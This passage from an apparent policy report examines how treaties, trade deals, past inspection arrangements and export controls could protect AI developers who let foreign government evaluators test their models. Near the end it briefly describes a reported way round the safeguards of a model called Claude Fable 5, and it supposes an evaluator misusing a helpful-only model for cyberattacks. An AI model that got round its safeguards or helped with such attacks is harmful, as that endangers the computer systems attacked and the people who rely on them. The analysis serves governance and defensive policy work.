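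This makes the law much better at compensating a company than at deterring a theft. Take the earlier hypothetical of a $50 million secret and a 50% chance of detecting the leak. With a 2% chance of collecting from a foreign state, the company can expect to recover $500,000. If it can claim at home instead, with a 50% chance of success, it can expect $12.5 million. The foreign state's expected penalty does not rise unless Washington recovers its payment from that state. But Washington has its own money at stake, which gives it a reason to vet inspectors carefully and pursue the thief.

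No company is publicly known to have won compensation this way, and the law covers only inspections under the convention, so it would not help a developer that voluntarily showed a model to a Chinese institute. The developer could bring an ordinary constitutional claim, but *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) suggests that it would probably fail. In that case, the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation for revealing data that a pesticide maker had submitted under a guarantee of secrecy. But the government owed nothing for data the company had submitted knowing that the agency might disclose them. An AI developer would therefore want a written guarantee from the US government before the test, and preferably a new act of Congress.

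### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also sends inspectors into commercial plants to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. INFCIRC/153, the model for its agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons, requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may not pass what it learns to any other state, organisation or person, with narrow exceptions for its own board and for staff who need the information.

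The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, gives inspectors wider access and requires a "stringent regime" against leaks, including rules for staff and a procedure for breaches. It also provides for managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a bomb.

The United States and China already had nuclear weapons when these rules were written, so each has its own agreement with the IAEA, under which it offers some civilian sites for inspection. Both have an additional protocol, though China's is much narrower than the IAEA's model protocol. Under INFCIRC/153, either the inspected state or the agency can send most disputes to three arbitrators, but a company can't, and the agreements create no fund to compensate it. Iran has accused the IAEA of leaking its secrets to hostile governments. The agency denies this, and no arbitrator is publicly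 known to have ruled on such a complaint.

### Test data given to regulators

A drug company that wants to sell abroad has to show foreign regulators its unpublished trial results. Article 39.3 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, covers such data when a government requires them to approve a drug or farm chemical that contains a new chemical entity. The government must protect the data "against unfair commercial use" and keep them secret unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or it has taken steps to prevent unfair use. The agreement has bound the United States since 1995 and China since it joined the organisation in 2001.

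The article names only two kinds of product, so it would not cover an AI model even if a country made testing compulsory. Few disputes have clarified its meaning even for those products. The United States complained about Argentina's treatment of test data, among other things, in 1999 and 2000, but the two governments settled in 2002 without agreeing on what the article meant.

Only governments can bring complaints under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. A panel hears each complaint, but the losing side can now block the ruling by appealing. The organization's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, when the United States was refusing to approve new ones. TRIPS also has an exception for essential security interests, and the United States maintains that each country may judge for itself when the exception applies. A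 government accused of misusing a foreign AI company's secrets would probably invoke it.

### The Phase One trade deal

The closest thing to an NDA between the United States and China is in the trade deal they signed on 15 January 2020. The deal's text is published as USTR's *Economic and Trade Agreement*, after the Office of the US Trade Representative. Under Article 1.9, China must forbid its officials and outside experts to make unauthorised disclosures of trade secrets that companies submit in criminal, civil, administrative or regulatory proceedings. Chinese agencies must:

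- ask only for information they need, and show it only to officials who need it
- keep it secure
- exclude outside experts who compete with the company or have a financial interest in the result
- let companies seek exemptions from disclosure and challenge disclosures to third parties
- punish leaks severely enough to deter them, with penalties that include fines, dismissal and prison.

Most of these duties resemble the terms of a developer's access agreement. The United States did not accept a matching list, but affirmed that its existing rules were equivalent. The Trade Secrets Act supports that claim, because federal officials who violate it can already be sent to prison.

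The article has three weaknesses that matter for AI. A voluntary safety test may not count as a "proceeding". The article bans only unauthorised disclosure, so a ministry could authorise its institute to share what it had learned. And because it covers only disclosure, it would not clearly stop a government from using a developer's method in its own military programme.

Article 2.3 partly fills the first gap. It obliges both countries to protect sensitive technical information that foreigners disclose in "any administrative, regulatory, or other review processes", though it prescribes no penalties. A voluntary test fits that wording better. The two governments could also write something more specific, as they did for infant formula. In another part of the deal, China promised not to disclose trade secrets that companies provide when they register formula.

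A company can use some of these rules itself. Under Article 1.5, if the company shows that a defendant had the opportunity to obtain its secret and is using materially the same information, the defendant has to prove its innocence. An American developer could therefore sue a Chinese company that had received a leaked method from a state evaluator, without proving exactly how the method got there. The developer would still have to win in a Chinese court, perhaps against a company that the Chinese government wanted to succeed.

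Only governments can complain that the deal itself has been broken. The complaint goes first to an office in the accused government, and officials have 21 days to settle it. Deputy ministers then have until day 45, after which the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier can take it up. The complaint need not name the company, which helps if it fears retaliation.

If the talks fail, the complaining government can suspend one of its own obligations or take another proportionate measure. The other side may not retaliate if it considers this to be in good faith. If it considers it to be in bad faith, its remedy is to leave the agreement. *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020), a post on a trade-law blog, calls the process "unilateral". No neutral judge decides who is right, so the chapter is a self-enforcing agreement.

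The United States has accused China of breaking the deal as a whole. In October 2025 the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation, and USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) lists apparent failures on intellectual property, forced technology transfer, agriculture and financial services. The notice puts the shortfall in China's promised purchases at more than $217 billion, but it gives no example of an official leaking a company's secret. It relies on an American statute and mentions no complaint under the deal's own procedure. In February 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it had upheld the agreement, according to GMT8 Press' *The spokesperson for the Ministry of Commerce answered reporters' questions* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), updated in May, reports no outcome. It is therefore unclear how well Article 1.9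 works, and a developer relying on it would be depending on a deal that the United States says China has already broken.

### Secrets shared between allies

The United States has signed general agreements on the security of information with dozens of allies and partners. The recipient typically promises to protect classified information roughly as strictly as the sender does, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and not to pass it to a third country without consent. It also promises to respect patents and trade secrets, and to investigate and report any leak. Each side can usually send experts to examine the other's security.

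The United States and China have no publicly known agreement to protect classified information they share with each other. Even between allies, such an agreement would normally cover a developer's secrets only if a government had classified them and sent them through official channels. The developer could not enforce the agreement, because governments generally settle disputes over it by consultation and exclude the courts.

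These agreements survive breaches because the partners want to keep sharing. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an American contractor, leaked many secret British documents along with American ones. The United States charged him with espionage, and Britain kept exchanging intelligence with the Americans. Britain had reason to see the leak as a failure of American security rather than a hostile act by Washington. American officials would be much less likely to see a leak from a Chinese institute as only a security failure.

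The table compares these rules from the point of view of a company whose secret has leaked.

| Rules | Are the US and China both bound? | Who decides a dispute? | Can a company act itself? | Has a breach been tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | The OPCW's Director-General investigates; the Confidentiality Commission mediates, and can rule if two states agree | No | Yes, in the Douma leaks, which involved no company secret |
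| US compensation law, section 6713 | US only | US federal courts | Yes, against the US government | No publicly known award |
| Nuclear safeguards | Yes, through separate agreements with the IAEA | Under the model agreement, arbitrators between the state and the IAEA | No | Accusations, but no known ruling |
| TRIPS Article 39.3 | Yes, for drugs and farm chemicals | A WTO panel, with no working appeal | Not at the WTO; only under national law | One dispute, settled without a ruling |
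| Phase One Article 1.9 | China has the detailed duties; the US affirms that its rules are equivalent | The two governments, by negotiation | Not under the deal; it can sue under national law | No known case of a leak by officials |
| Security-of-information agreements | No known agreement between them | The two governments, by consultation | No | Yes, between allies |

### When access itself gives the visitor an ability

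All these rules protect information, such as a formula or a test file, but a visitor with access to a powerful model can also use it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues see a similar problem in any deal to transfer AI knowledge or resources to another state. They think the main limit on such deals is whether the recipient can credibly show that it won't use what it receives against the sender, and they expect better technology to help only a little.

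The contrast with older treaties is smaller than it may appear, since the design of a uranium centrifuge would also give a dangerous ability to whoever obtained it. The OPCW policy takes account of this by requiring the Director-General to consider whether a disclosure would give someone a "particular or selective advantage". In both the chemical and the nuclear systems, negotiators added to promises of secrecy by letting the host withhold the most dangerous knowledge from inspectors. American law forbids inspectors to send chemical samples from the United States to a foreign laboratory, where someone could analyse them for other purposes. Structured access applies the same idea to AI by keeping the weights on the developer's servers.

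Secrets are harder to protect when outsiders inspect an AI model than when they inspect a chemical plant. A chemist can test for a banned substance and learn nothing else about the plant, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can plan a serious cyberattack usually has to read the plan, which may itself be dangerous. The developer could have software score the answers and show the evaluator only the result, though the evaluator would then have to trust the software.

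Inspectors also never operate the plant they visit, whereas an evaluator runs the model throughout the test. If Lena's institute used a helpful-only version of the model to attack a real power company, it might not disclose anything, so a confidentiality clause might not cover the worst misuse. The agreement would also have to forbid any use outside the test, and the developer would need logs to check compliance.

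Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also work for an international organisation and may not tell their own governments what they have seen. Two governments could not simply copy this protection into an access agreement, because if a Chinese state institute tested an American model under the same rule, its staff would be forbidden to report to their employer.

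## When have companies shown sensitive technology to officials of a rival state?

In four well-documented cases, companies opened sensitive technology or records to people who answered to a rival government or its state-owned industry. These companies took a bigger risk than the owners of chemical plants do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Huawei's source code in Britain

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, won a large share of BT's network upgrade in 2004 and went on to supply most of Britain's other big operators. British officials worried that weaknesses in the equipment, deliberate or not, might let an attacker spy on the networks or shut them down. In 2010 Huawei agreed with the government to open a testing centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, called the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC).

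The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) describes a centre with obligations to both Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned it and paid for everything, including salaries. But the staff had to be British nationals with the same level of security clearance as Britain's intelligence officers, and they signed the Official Secrets Act. Their main duty was to satisfy GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where the centre's managing director had worked for 40 years. When he retired, GCHQ and Huawei jointly interviewed candidates to replace him, and Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen confirmed their choice. The vetting made recruitment hard, and some new staff resigned when they saw the security questionnaire.

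A parliamentary committee doubted that the evaluation centre's staff could be independent while Huawei paid them. It wanted GCHQ to employ them or at least supervise them more closely, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The government chose closer supervision because it thought the existing arrangement was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. The arrangement also benefited Huawei, since its source code stayed inside a company it owned. From 2014 a board oversaw the centre, chaired by a GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

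Both sides also had to be satisfied that the building was secure. When the centre moved in 2018, British security teams inspected the new premises, and Huawei's own teams approved them to hold all of the company's source code. The oversight board's rules contained a nondisclosure clause much like Lena's NDA, but it did not limit the board's annual report. The board considered Huawei's claims that something was commercially sensitive, but could still publish what it needed to explain a security risk. METR's staff at Anthropic have less freedom to publish, since Anthropic interprets the redaction categories.

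The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and offered only limited assurance that British operators could manage the long-term risk. The centre had examined 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the operators. The software for one type of mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A later release had only six copies, but apparently still included code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Every member of the board, including Huawei's executives, agreed to the report's text.

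The report did not blame the Chinese state for the defects. Huawei (2019) replied that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors" (secret ways in), but the report did not establish this. Programmers write source code, and other software turns it into the program that runs on the equipment. The centre had read the source code but could not show that it matched the programs in British networks, because Huawei's build process was too disorderly to repeat. So the running programs could in theory have contained a backdoor that was not in the code the centre read. By the end of 2020, Huawei had supplied matching code for eight product builds.

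Huawei also took a risk, because GCHQ might use the flaws it learned about to hack Huawei equipment in other countries. There is no public evidence that it has. But Western spies did not depend on the centre to get Huawei's secrets. In 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers.

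American export controls then undermined the arrangement. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British business, including the centre, on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) explains that Huawei transferred the centre to a new company outside the list in November 2020 to keep it working. The United States had tightened the rules again in May 2020, and British officials feared that they could no longer vouch for some of Huawei's products. That July the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027, a decision that Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* links to the American rules. Ten years of openness had helped Huawei keep its British customers for a time, but American policy helped to take much of that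 business away.

### Windows source code in Beijing

In January 2003 Microsoft began offering to show governments the source code of Windows, to stop them from switching to Linux, a rival operating system whose code anyone can read (Galli, 2003, *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program*). Officials could view the code online and visit the company's headquarters for a week or two (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003, *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments*). The offer included some beta versions, which are test versions of unfinished software, so it came close to pre-deployment access.

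China joined in February. Microsoft (2003) announced that the China Information Technology Security Certification Center (CNITSEC) had signed up and that Bill Gates had briefed President Jiang Zemin on the deal. Microsoft had much to gain from it. The company planned to invest $750 million in China between 2003 and 2005, according to InternetNews' *Gates Lets China Peek Through Windows*, and wanted the government's help against rampant piracy.

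CNITSEC opened a laboratory in Beijing in September 2003 for reviewing Microsoft's source code. Seven other Chinese organisations also signed agreements for controlled access to the code there, according to Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003). Two were government institutes, including one under a security ministry, and the other five were companies, one of which, Topsec, sold network security products. Microsoft was therefore trusting both the Chinese state and part of the country's software industry.

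Microsoft gained more control in September 2016, when it opened a Transparency Center in Beijing, one of five worldwide. Microsoft's *Program Overview* describes these centres as secure rooms where officials can inspect code in depth, and a separate web portal as offering read-only access to selected code. Governments pay nothing for this access.

American officials had doubts about the people reading the code. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, the State Department noted that Topsec had employed a well-known Chinese hacker in 2002 and 2003. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future concluded that China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, ran CNITSEC. Neither finding proves that anyone used Microsoft's code in an attack, and hackers often find flaws in Windows without seeing the source. But Microsoft would have struggled to notice if someone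 had spotted a weakness in the laboratory and exploited it elsewhere.

Copied files can sometimes be traced to the company that received them. When part of the Windows 2000 source code appeared online in 2004, clues in the files pointed to Mainsoft, a business partner that had licensed it. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from a programme that gives security firms early warning of flaws. Code for attacking one of those flaws had appeared on a Chinese website, and the researcher who discovered the flaw recognised his own data in it. Microsoft kept the programme's other Chinese members.

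The Chinese government did not promise to keep buying Windows. It excluded Windows 8 from central government purchases in 2014, and in 2024 the *Financial Times* reported new guidelines that favoured Chinese operating systems. Microsoft still lists China among the locations of its centres. Closing the Chinese centre would give officials another reason to buy Chinese software.

### Chinese audit files in Hong Kong

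The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. It does this in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong kept it from inspecting fully there. An auditor's working papers can include contracts, customer records and, for a state-owned company, information that China treats as a state secret. Chinese law restricted sending such papers abroad, so an accounting firm in Shanghai could not have decided on its own to let the inspectors in.

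In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, under which a company could lose its American listing if inspectors could not fully examine its auditor for three years in a row. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022. The PCAOB issued its first formal finding of obstruction in 2021. About 200 companies based in China were at risk of delisting, according to The National Law Review (2022).

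On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with China's securities regulator and Ministry of Finance. Two further protocols cover inspections and investigations, as Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* explains. The governments did not publish the text, which built on narrower arrangements from the 2010s, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three terms:

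- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors see complete working papers, with nothing removed, and can keep information they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from anyone who worked on those audits.

China's regulator described the same deal differently. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) reports the regulator as saying that the Americans get the papers through Chinese regulators, who also take part in interviews. Both descriptions can be true if the Chinese officials pass on all the papers and mostly listen during interviews, but an accountant may speak less freely with them in the room. OpenAI's restrictions on talking to evaluators raise a similar worry.

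More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November 2022. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and examined four audits at each. Under view-only procedures, they could read but not copy a few sensitive details, such as personal data. In December the PCAOB concluded that it had received complete access and withdrew its finding of obstruction. Gary Gensler, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in a statement reproduced by CCH (2022) that the promise had held "at least in 2022" and that access had to continue.

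China had already reduced what the American inspectors could find. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Chinese rules also require companies to get approval before they give state secrets to their auditors. Secrets kept out of the working papers don't need to be redacted, so China could promise the inspectors complete files and still keep its most sensitive material from them.

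In May 2023 the PCAOB reported that its inspections had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. That November it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. China continued to allow inspections in 2023 after the first critical reports. The delisting law remained in force, and the PCAOB could again find obstruction if access stopped.

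### American satellites on Chinese rockets

In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let China launch American-made satellites. China offered cheap launches, but its Long March rockets were closely related to its nuclear missiles, and some used the same boosters. The two governments therefore signed an agreement on protecting American technology in December 1988 and replaced it in 1993. Kan's *China* (2003), a report for Congress, describes what followed.

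The safeguards were meant to let Chinese engineers learn the satellite's size, weight and connections, which they needed to mount it on the rocket, but not how it worked inside. Under the American licences, Defense Department monitors attended technical meetings and launches. But the monitoring depended on which department had issued the licence, and three launches in 1995 and 1996 went ahead without it. A former monitor, Al Coates, told Congress that employees of the satellite maker Hughes often discussed sensitive matters carelessly even when he was there, and that his superiors did not respond to his reports.

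The worst trouble followed failed launches. In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded with a Hughes satellite on board, and in February 1996 another destroyed a satellite made by Loral. Insurers would not cover further launches until someone outside China had confirmed the cause. Loral set up a committee of satellite companies to review the Chinese investigation. It met first in California and then in Beijing, with 22 Chinese participants at the Beijing meeting. Members interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technical staff and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. No US monitor was present, and some meetings took place in hotel rooms that Chinese intelligence could have bugged.

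Loral admitted that the committee gave its report to the Chinese before consulting the State Department, contrary to company policy. Its executives told the government in May 1996, soon after they found out. Loral maintained that Chinese engineers had already traced the failure to a faulty solder joint and that the committee had passed on no significant technology. A Commerce Department official had cleared Hughes's 1995 review without consulting the State Department or the Defense Department.

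American agencies disagreed about the damage. A Defense Department study concluded in 1997 that the companies' help had harmed national security by improving the guidance of Chinese missiles, while CIA analysts found no cause for concern about proliferation. A later Defense Department assessment concluded that Hughes had shown China serious flaws in China's modelling of the forces on a rocket in flight, but that the help had probably not changed the military balance. China reported 28 successful launches in a row after 1996. The American advice may have contributed to that record, but Chinese engineers had strong reasons to fix their rockets anyway.

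The penalties fell on the American companies, not on the Chinese engineers or their employers. In 2002 Loral agreed to pay a $14 million civil fine over seven years, interest-free, without admitting wrongdoing, according to The Washington Times (2002). It also had to spend at least $6 million on export compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled 123 charges for $32 million in March 2003, SpaceNews reports. Satellite Today's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003) reports that each company also had to appoint an outsider as a special compliance officer.

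By then the launches had stopped. Congress moved satellite licensing back to the State Department in March 1999, and American sanctions over missile sales blocked satellite exports to China from September 2001. The settlement did not reopen business with China, although an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing, Hughes to Pay $32 Million for Helping China With Technology* had thought it might. Congress relaxed satellite controls for most countries in 2013 but kept the ban on China. The loss was not all on one side. Kan notes that American intelligence had reportedly learned about China's missiles from information about its space rockets.

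### Did the threat of losing a market open the door?

The table compares the four arrangements on the conditions that seem most likely to matter for AI.

| Condition | Huawei in Britain | Microsoft in China | Chinese audit files | American satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market at stake | Sales to British telecoms operators | Sales to the Chinese government, which could choose Linux | American listings of about 200 companies | Cheap launches, insurance and Chinese satellite orders |
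| Consent of the home government | No formal Chinese approval is publicly known | No specific US approval is publicly known | China refused for years, then agreed | The US licensed launches but did not properly authorise the failure reviews |
| Control of the room | Huawei's building, which both sides approved | A Chinese laboratory in 2003, a Microsoft centre from 2016 | Hong Kong, with Chinese regulators involved | US monitors at most launches, none at the failure reviews |
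| Ability to detect a leak | Good for copied files, poor for remembered flaws | Good for copied files, poor for remembered flaws | Some, if inspectors published or used a company's secrets | Poor, because the advice was spoken and hard to separate from China's own work |
| Reciprocity | None known | None known | Equal rights on paper | No equivalent access, though each side learned about the other |

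Companies had a commercial reason to open up in all four cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have recorded these cases if the companies had refused. The audit dispute is more convincing because it allows a comparison over time. For more than a decade, Chinese companies could sell shares in New York without full inspections, and China did not allow them. It agreed to full inspections less than two years after Congress threatened to stop uninspected companies from selling shares there. Other things also changed, including a slump in Chinese share prices that made losing foreign investors more harmful, but the timing suggests that the threat mattered a great deal.

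The five state-owned companies faced the same threat and left the market instead. Symantec, an American security company, made a similar choice in Russia. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, SAP and others had let Russian-approved laboratories examine their source code in order to sell there. Symantec stopped allowing these reviews because it did not trust one laboratory to be independent of the Russian government, and it gave up some sales as a result. So the prospect of losing a market does not always persuade a company to open up, and the decision depends on how much the secret is worth.

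A hypothetical calculation shows why. If access raised a company's chance of keeping a $1 billion market from 50% to 80%, it would be worth $300 million on average. The company would gain even if it were certain to lose a secret worth $50 million. But if the secret were worth $5 billion, the company should refuse once the risk of losing it exceeded 6%. Microsoft's and Huawei's experiences suggest that 80% may be optimistic, because a government can accept the access and later buy from someone else.

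Pressure on a company is also useless if its government has the final say. Loral and Hughes were willing to talk to Chinese engineers, and the US government punished them for it. Chinese auditors had strong reasons to satisfy the PCAOB, but could not do so until the Chinese government agreed. The delisting law worked because it threatened Chinese companies' access to American capital, which the Chinese government cared about. AI developers in either country currently face no comparable threat.

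Reciprocity seems to have mattered less. China's securities regulator stressed that the audit agreement gave both sides equal rights. That probably made the agreement easier to defend at home, although far more Chinese companies list in New York than American companies do in Shanghai. Britain offered Huawei customers in return, rather than source code, and China did the same for Microsoft. Governments without a market to offer may need to trade access for access, as the American and Chinese nuclear laboratories did in the 1990s.

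### How far does a model resemble source code or an audit file?

An audit file is the least like an AI model. It records what a company did last year, and much of it soon goes out of date. An inspector who memorised every page would learn some business secrets but gain no new technical ability.

Source code review is a closer parallel to AI model access. Someone who reads the code may find a flaw to exploit, just as an evaluator may find a jailbreak, and may learn methods worth copying. But Windows and most of the Huawei products in Banbury were already on sale. Chinese officials could run Windows without the review, which only let them see its source code. By contrast, an evaluator with pre-deployment access to an AI model usually sees little of its internals but can use it before anyone outside the company can buy it.

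This advantage may last only until launch for an ordinary version of a model. Companies never sell helpful-only versions or models they keep for internal use, so access to those could give a foreign government an ability it could not get by waiting. A read-only room would not help, because the evaluator has to run the model.

AI evaluators face a problem much like the Huawei centre's trouble in matching code to products. An evaluator who queries a model through an API has to trust that the developer will release the same model with the same safeguards. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. "This is the model we tested" is such a claim, and Huawei needed years to support the equivalent claim for eight builds. The task may be easier for AI, since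 a developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights. But someone trusted by both sides would have to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the model that answers the evaluator's questions.

The satellites are the best guide to the risk of letting a rival use a technology without inspecting it. China launched them without opening them, much as an evaluator can query a model without seeing its weights. Keeping them closed protected the hardware fairly well, but engineers gave away advice while trying to answer a legitimate question about safety. An AI developer's staff could make the same mistake while explaining a failed test. The model itself can also give advice. An evaluator testing its programming skills could ask it to find the fault in real missile software or in a Chinese AI company's training code, and the request might look like any other test question.

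## Can a developer share a model abroad without its own government's permission?

The US government may be able to forbid a test even if the American developer and the foreign evaluator agree on every term. The satellite makers paid heavy fines for giving China technical advice without proper authorisation. An AI developer may need similar permission, depending largely on whether letting a foreigner use a model on American servers counts as an export. No court has settled that question, but in June 2026 the US government demanded a licence anyway, with immediate effect. China's laws are at least as open-ended as the American ones.

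### When does using a model count as an export?

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that leave the United States. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use something. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, and many exports need none.

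An export can also take place inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who gives controlled source code to a Chinese citizen working in California on a temporary visa has exported it to China under this rule. The rule does not apply to green card holders.

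*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might try to control: a model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Model weights fit export control law best, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the list of controlled items. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS removed the entry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer could still need a licence to send weights to certain recipients, such as a military user in China or an organisation on the Entity List. But under structured access the weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the developer's own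 foreign staff.

Export rules may also cover a model's answers, though less obviously, because information necessary for developing a controlled item can itself count as "technology", and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Lena worked for a foreign government and a helpful-only model wrote her a working cyberattack, the answer might be an export even if her access to the model was not. Most answers would not raise this problem, but the ones government evaluators ask for might.

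Access is the hardest of the three to fit into the regulations. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That advice applied only if the foreign users could not download the software or receive code, a licence key or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let BIS regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The vote suggests most members thought BIS lacked that power. The bill had not become law by June.

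The *Harvard Law Review* essay gives further reasons to doubt that access is an export. Users of a hosted model never see its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

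The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, or copying a model from its answers, which may reveal much of what the weights would. The essay answers that object code carries a similar risk and the rule still doesn't cover it. That seems right under the existing rule, though Congress could reasonably decide that distillation is a bigger threat. The distillation argument is weak for a short test with a query limit and full logs, and much stronger for an ordinary customer with thousands of accounts.

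Deeper tests are legally riskier. When the engineer explains the safety filter to Lena, she receives technology in the ordinary sense of the word, just as Chinese rocket engineers did from Loral's committee. The developer may need a licence for that conversation, depending on whether the regulations control the information and on who employs Lena. The exception for published software doesn't cover an unreleased model, though the *Harvard Law Review* essay says it might have helped Anthropic once its model was on sale.

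### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. From then on, it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without publishing a rule or inviting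 comments. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some the company might have needed to fix the problem. It also covered foreign governments, so it cut off UK AISI, which had recently helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

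The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had reported a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the flaw made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its conduct had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

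Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, called the jailbreak narrow. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said recalling models on such grounds would halt almost all new releases in the industry.

Later tests by Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the result, supported part of this defence. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledges that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But it reports that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If the results are right, the Amazon report did not show a new danger. It could still have shown that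 the safeguards were easier to get round than officials had believed, which would matter more for a model as capable as Mythos.

Critics also suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Worry about hacking therefore seems to have been at least part of the motive.

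The June order applied to every foreign person, and that breadth was the weakest part of its legal case. One provision that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users and uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person. The provision does not appear to be aimed at a British civil servant or a Canadian lawyer. An order that named Chinese military intelligence would have fitted the text much better, so the doubts about the June order would only partly reassure a developer that wanted to work with a Chinese government institute.

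Lutnick also relied on a power in the 2018 Act to set "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible but doubted that remote use of a model was an export.

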